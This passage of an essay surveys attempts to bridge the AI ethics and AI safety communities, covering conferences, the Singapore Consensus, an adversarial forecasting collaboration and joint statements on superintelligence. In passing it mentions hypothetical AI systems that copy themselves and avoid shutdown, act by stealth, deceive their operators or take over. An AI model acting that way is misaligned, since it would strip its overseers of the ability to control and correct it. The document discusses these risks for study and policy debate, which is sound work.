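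Baum also rewrote part of a 2016 newspaper article by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft. Crawford had called warnings about superintelligence "hand-wringing" that distracted from the sexism and racism in existing algorithms. In Baum's version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI as a scientific feat. He puts discrimination early in his list of problems and the existential threat last, writing that "there may be some chance" of it. Crawford could have accepted this version with few changes, while Nick Bostrom would have had to accept much less emphasis on his main concern. Baum thought the futurists would still benefit, because some people who began to care about near-term effects would come to care about later ones.

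A common opponent is not enough to unite the two camps. In 2018, plenty of AI researchers thought the social effects of their work were someone else's responsibility, but few people now say they build AI only for its own sake. AI companies say their products will benefit humanity, and so do people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so all of them could call themselves societalists. The angriest exchanges of 2023 were also largely between people who cared about AI's effects on society and wanted more regulation. The two camps don't always see the same people as opponents, either. Many safety researchers work for AI companies, which many ethics researchers regard as the source of the problem.

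Baum expected societalists to keep disagreeing about which effects matter most, and called this normal ethical and political debate. He looked for projects that need "no compromise or other sacrifice", which leaves open what to do when compromise is needed. If a committee has time for only one more hearing, its members could share a concern for society and still disagree about whether to discuss hiring software or loss of control. Baum also mentioned a proposal for laws general enough to outlast changes in technology, such as a duty to choose the design "more beneficial to society". The two camps could still spend years disputing what such a law required.

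### Sociotechnical safety

Five years later, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked safety researchers to change their methods. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), they argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the teams working on harm from current systems. They thought only a "sociotechnical approach", which also considers the people and institutions around an AI system, could limit either current or future dangers.

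For example, an engineer might design a reliable way to switch off a model that misbehaves. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask who has the authority to use it, whether that person would notice the problem in time, and whether the company would punish them for stopping a profitable service. These questions matter as much for an AI takeover as for a faulty hiring system, so safety researchers could take them up without caring any less about extinction. They would have to stop assuming that engineers can make a system safe on their own. Ethics researchers would have to change less, since many already work this way, but they would have to accept future dangers as a proper subject.

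The call led to some joint work. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) then proposed research topics in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. Their group included the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, as well as Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who had defended the broad definition of AI safety. The group acknowledges that different priorities have led to conflict, but finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes people want.

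### A shared conference

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both communities' concerns in its name. According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, a steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the first conference, held in Paris in February 2025, ended with a ten-point call to action. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

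Loss of control does not appear to dominate the papers. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, published in July 2026, contain 58 papers. Of the 25 listed alphabetically from Li to Scher, eight have titles about privacy, bias, health or the environment. Only two are clearly about losing control of advanced AI. One tests whether leading models can act by stealth, and the other proposes a treaty against building superintelligence too soon. Most of the others cover topics such as guardrails, driving simulators, benchmarks and law, which could interest either community.

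Yet some of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed found the bridging at the 2026 conference superficial. The proceedings are consistent with that view, since a paper on bias and a paper on stealth can appear in the same volume even if neither author went to the other's talk. Funding may also affect who feels welcome. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million for the association's general support, and a 2026 entry with the same title lists another $1.95 million. The institute campaigns on existential risk, so an ethics researcher could reasonably feel like an outsider at the conference, however many fairness papers the organisers accept.

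Roytburg and Miller, whose study of co-authorship is in the same proceedings, praise the association but want it to go further. They suggest joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This would create more ties between the groups, but some co-authors might be token, since a technical team could add a sociologist's name in the last week to meet the requirement. The organisers could check whether the same people keep working together when they are not required to.

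### Shared reports

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the risks of AI to inform governments. Roytburg and Miller complain that landmark international reports concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. This criticism is only partly fair to the International AI Safety Report. Bo and colleagues note that Bengio's group also called for records of how much harm deepfakes do and for experiments on manipulation by AI. These are present harms, but they are not the problems of bias and fairness that Roytburg and Miller found missing.

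*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which was designed to complement Bengio's report, is similar in this respect. Its main part has about 14 pages on building trustworthy systems, 10 on assessing risk, 6 on helping society withstand failures and misuse, and 4 on controlling systems in use. Loss of control has a short section, and much of the chapter on control is also relevant to it. No heading mentions bias, discrimination or privacy.

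The summary for policymakers covers more of today's problems. Its seven areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models with public weights, and loss of control. The main omission is discrimination. A researcher who studies biased hiring would have trouble finding a place in this agenda, though one who studies chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs would not. One possible reason is that the more than 100 contributors from 13 countries found it easier to agree that sexual images of children are wrong than to agree on what fairness requires.

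The choice of authors may matter too. Bengio, Russell and the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark sit on the 14-member steering committee, with Chinese and Singaporean scientists and the head of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The longer list of contributors includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, and two people from the Partnership on AI. Ethics researchers therefore contributed but had little part in steering the work.

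The agenda has broadened somewhat since the first meeting in April 2025. The 2025 edition had three areas: assessing risk, developing safe systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added society's resilience as a fourth, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Researchers in this area study, for example, how organisations report and respond to incidents, so engineers need help from people who understand institutions. This is close to what Lazar and Nelson had asked for, though the stated reason was the number of incidents, not their argument.

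### Two groups, 22 people and eight weeks

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together to find out why they disagree. Of the approaches tried so far, this comes closest to what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, because the participants have to address their disagreement directly. People can attend the same conference or contribute to the same report without discussing what divides them.

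The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that ran in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried about an existential catastrophe from AI and 11 who were sceptical. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and members of the wider effective altruism community recommended the experts who made up the worried group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. Both groups spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The table gives the median answer in each group.

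| | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
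| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its forecasts. Many participants attributed changes in their forecasts to something other than the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well. The groups largely agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed more about how quickly it would come to exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

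The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of a typical pair's gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points.

An invented example shows why a good question may do so little to narrow a disagreement. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She would raise this to 30% if evaluators found the dangerous ability and lower it to 10% if they didn't, and she thinks the two results equally likely. A sceptic starts at 0.12% and would rise to 1%, about eight times as high, if they found it. Both would have learned something from that finding, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 29. If the evaluators found nothing, the gap would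 shrink to about ten points.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about research on alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

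In a discussion below the summary, one reader suggested that the worried group had no choice about this, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it. Another replied that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people who have predicted well in the past. That is fair, but superforecasters are judged on questions that resolve fairly soon, and by Todd's count they have recently underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

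It is unclear how disappointing the result should be. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars can often test their rival theories with an experiment, which isn't possible for predictions about the year 2100. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), therefore presents the project as an exploration of the method's limits.

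The project also tested only part of the disagreement between the ethics and safety communities. It concerned the size of one risk, and most of the sceptics were professional-level forecasters rather than ethics researchers. An ethics researcher could accept the worried group's 20% estimate and still think society owes more to people whom an algorithm has already harmed.

### What rivals expect in the next few years

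Two groups of writers had more success by narrowing their question to the near future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, some of them attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

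Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then drafted a list of points they agreed on, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by the magazine Asterisk. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should regularly test the most advanced models. They also want stronger whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for companies that try to automate AI research in secret.

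*AI 2027* conceded that AI will be a fairly normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best humans can do. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in turn that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy such a system within the next decade. That concession is useful because it specifies in advance what would count against their theory.

The joint article left disagreements about the longer term unresolved. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had disputed six claims made by Kapoor and Narayanan, including that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground was hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The joint article avoided this difficulty by not addressing the worldviews.

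Agreement between rivals also doesn't guarantee that they are right. All five thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This already looks too cautious because, as Todd notes, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics as early as September 2026.

### Signing together

Signing a political statement takes much less effort than eight weeks of argument. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* lists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton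 among the signatories, along with evangelical leaders, a retired admiral and Prince Harry.

Even people who fear extinction disagreed about the wording. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, Nate Soares signed although he would have written it differently, and Kokotajlo signed while noting that it was not a detailed policy. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected that any real version of the ban would need a powerful global body, and that nobody could do the research needed to prove superintelligence safe. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

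The public lists of signatories show that some people from both communities will sign the same text. They don't show which ethics researchers refused, because someone whose name is missing may have objected, may not have heard about the statement, or may never sign such things.

The institute's next statement made a wider range of demands. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that unions, churches and campaign groups wrote it in several workshops and approved it in New Orleans. Its 33 principles include labels that show people when they are dealing with a bot and, in some cases, criminal liability for executives. The endorsers listed in Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Bengio and Russell, as well as Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded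 the AI Now Institute and has since left it. These two institutes have had very different priorities.

The institute also published a poll in which 80% of likely American voters preferred its approach and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The 80% figure probably overstates support for any single demand, because the institute's option combined human control with child protection, privacy and corporate liability. Someone who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose it.

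A third statement came closest to the ethics community's view. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) has 16 signatories, mostly former political leaders and prominent academics. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Nelson, the fairness researcher Cynthia Dwork, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and Crawford, whose article Baum had rewritten. The signatories call for urgent action on weapons, human rights and the environment, and want "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects. They warn that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic, but don't mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

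Bengio and Russell therefore signed a text that left out their best-known fear, and Crawford signed one that described AI's capabilities as growing exponentially. This is progress compared with the open letters of 2023, but it depends heavily on a few people. Bengio and Russell signed all three statements and helped steer the Singapore Consensus, and Russell is president of IASEAI.

### Why a joint signature doesn't settle research

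People can support the same policy for different reasons, and their research priorities depend on those reasons. One person may want to stop superintelligence because it could kill everyone, and another because it would give a few companies too much power. They can campaign together for years, but if a funder offers them $10 million, the first may want better tests for deception and the second a study of who owns the data centres.

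The ban on superintelligence also depends on researchers, because governments would lift it only after a broad scientific consensus that the technology was safe. The signatories did not agree on how to reach that consensus, and somebody would have to decide what counts as evidence of safety. An engineer might accept a long series of tests in which the model never resisted its operators. A sociotechnical researcher might also want to know how the operators behaved when stopping the model would have been expensive.

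Signatories of the call to broaden AI safety may also disagree about funding. Some may want new money for work on social effects, while others may want to move money away from research on takeovers, and signing the call commits them to neither. To find out how far they agree, they could write a joint call for research proposals with a fixed budget and decide together which projects to turn down.
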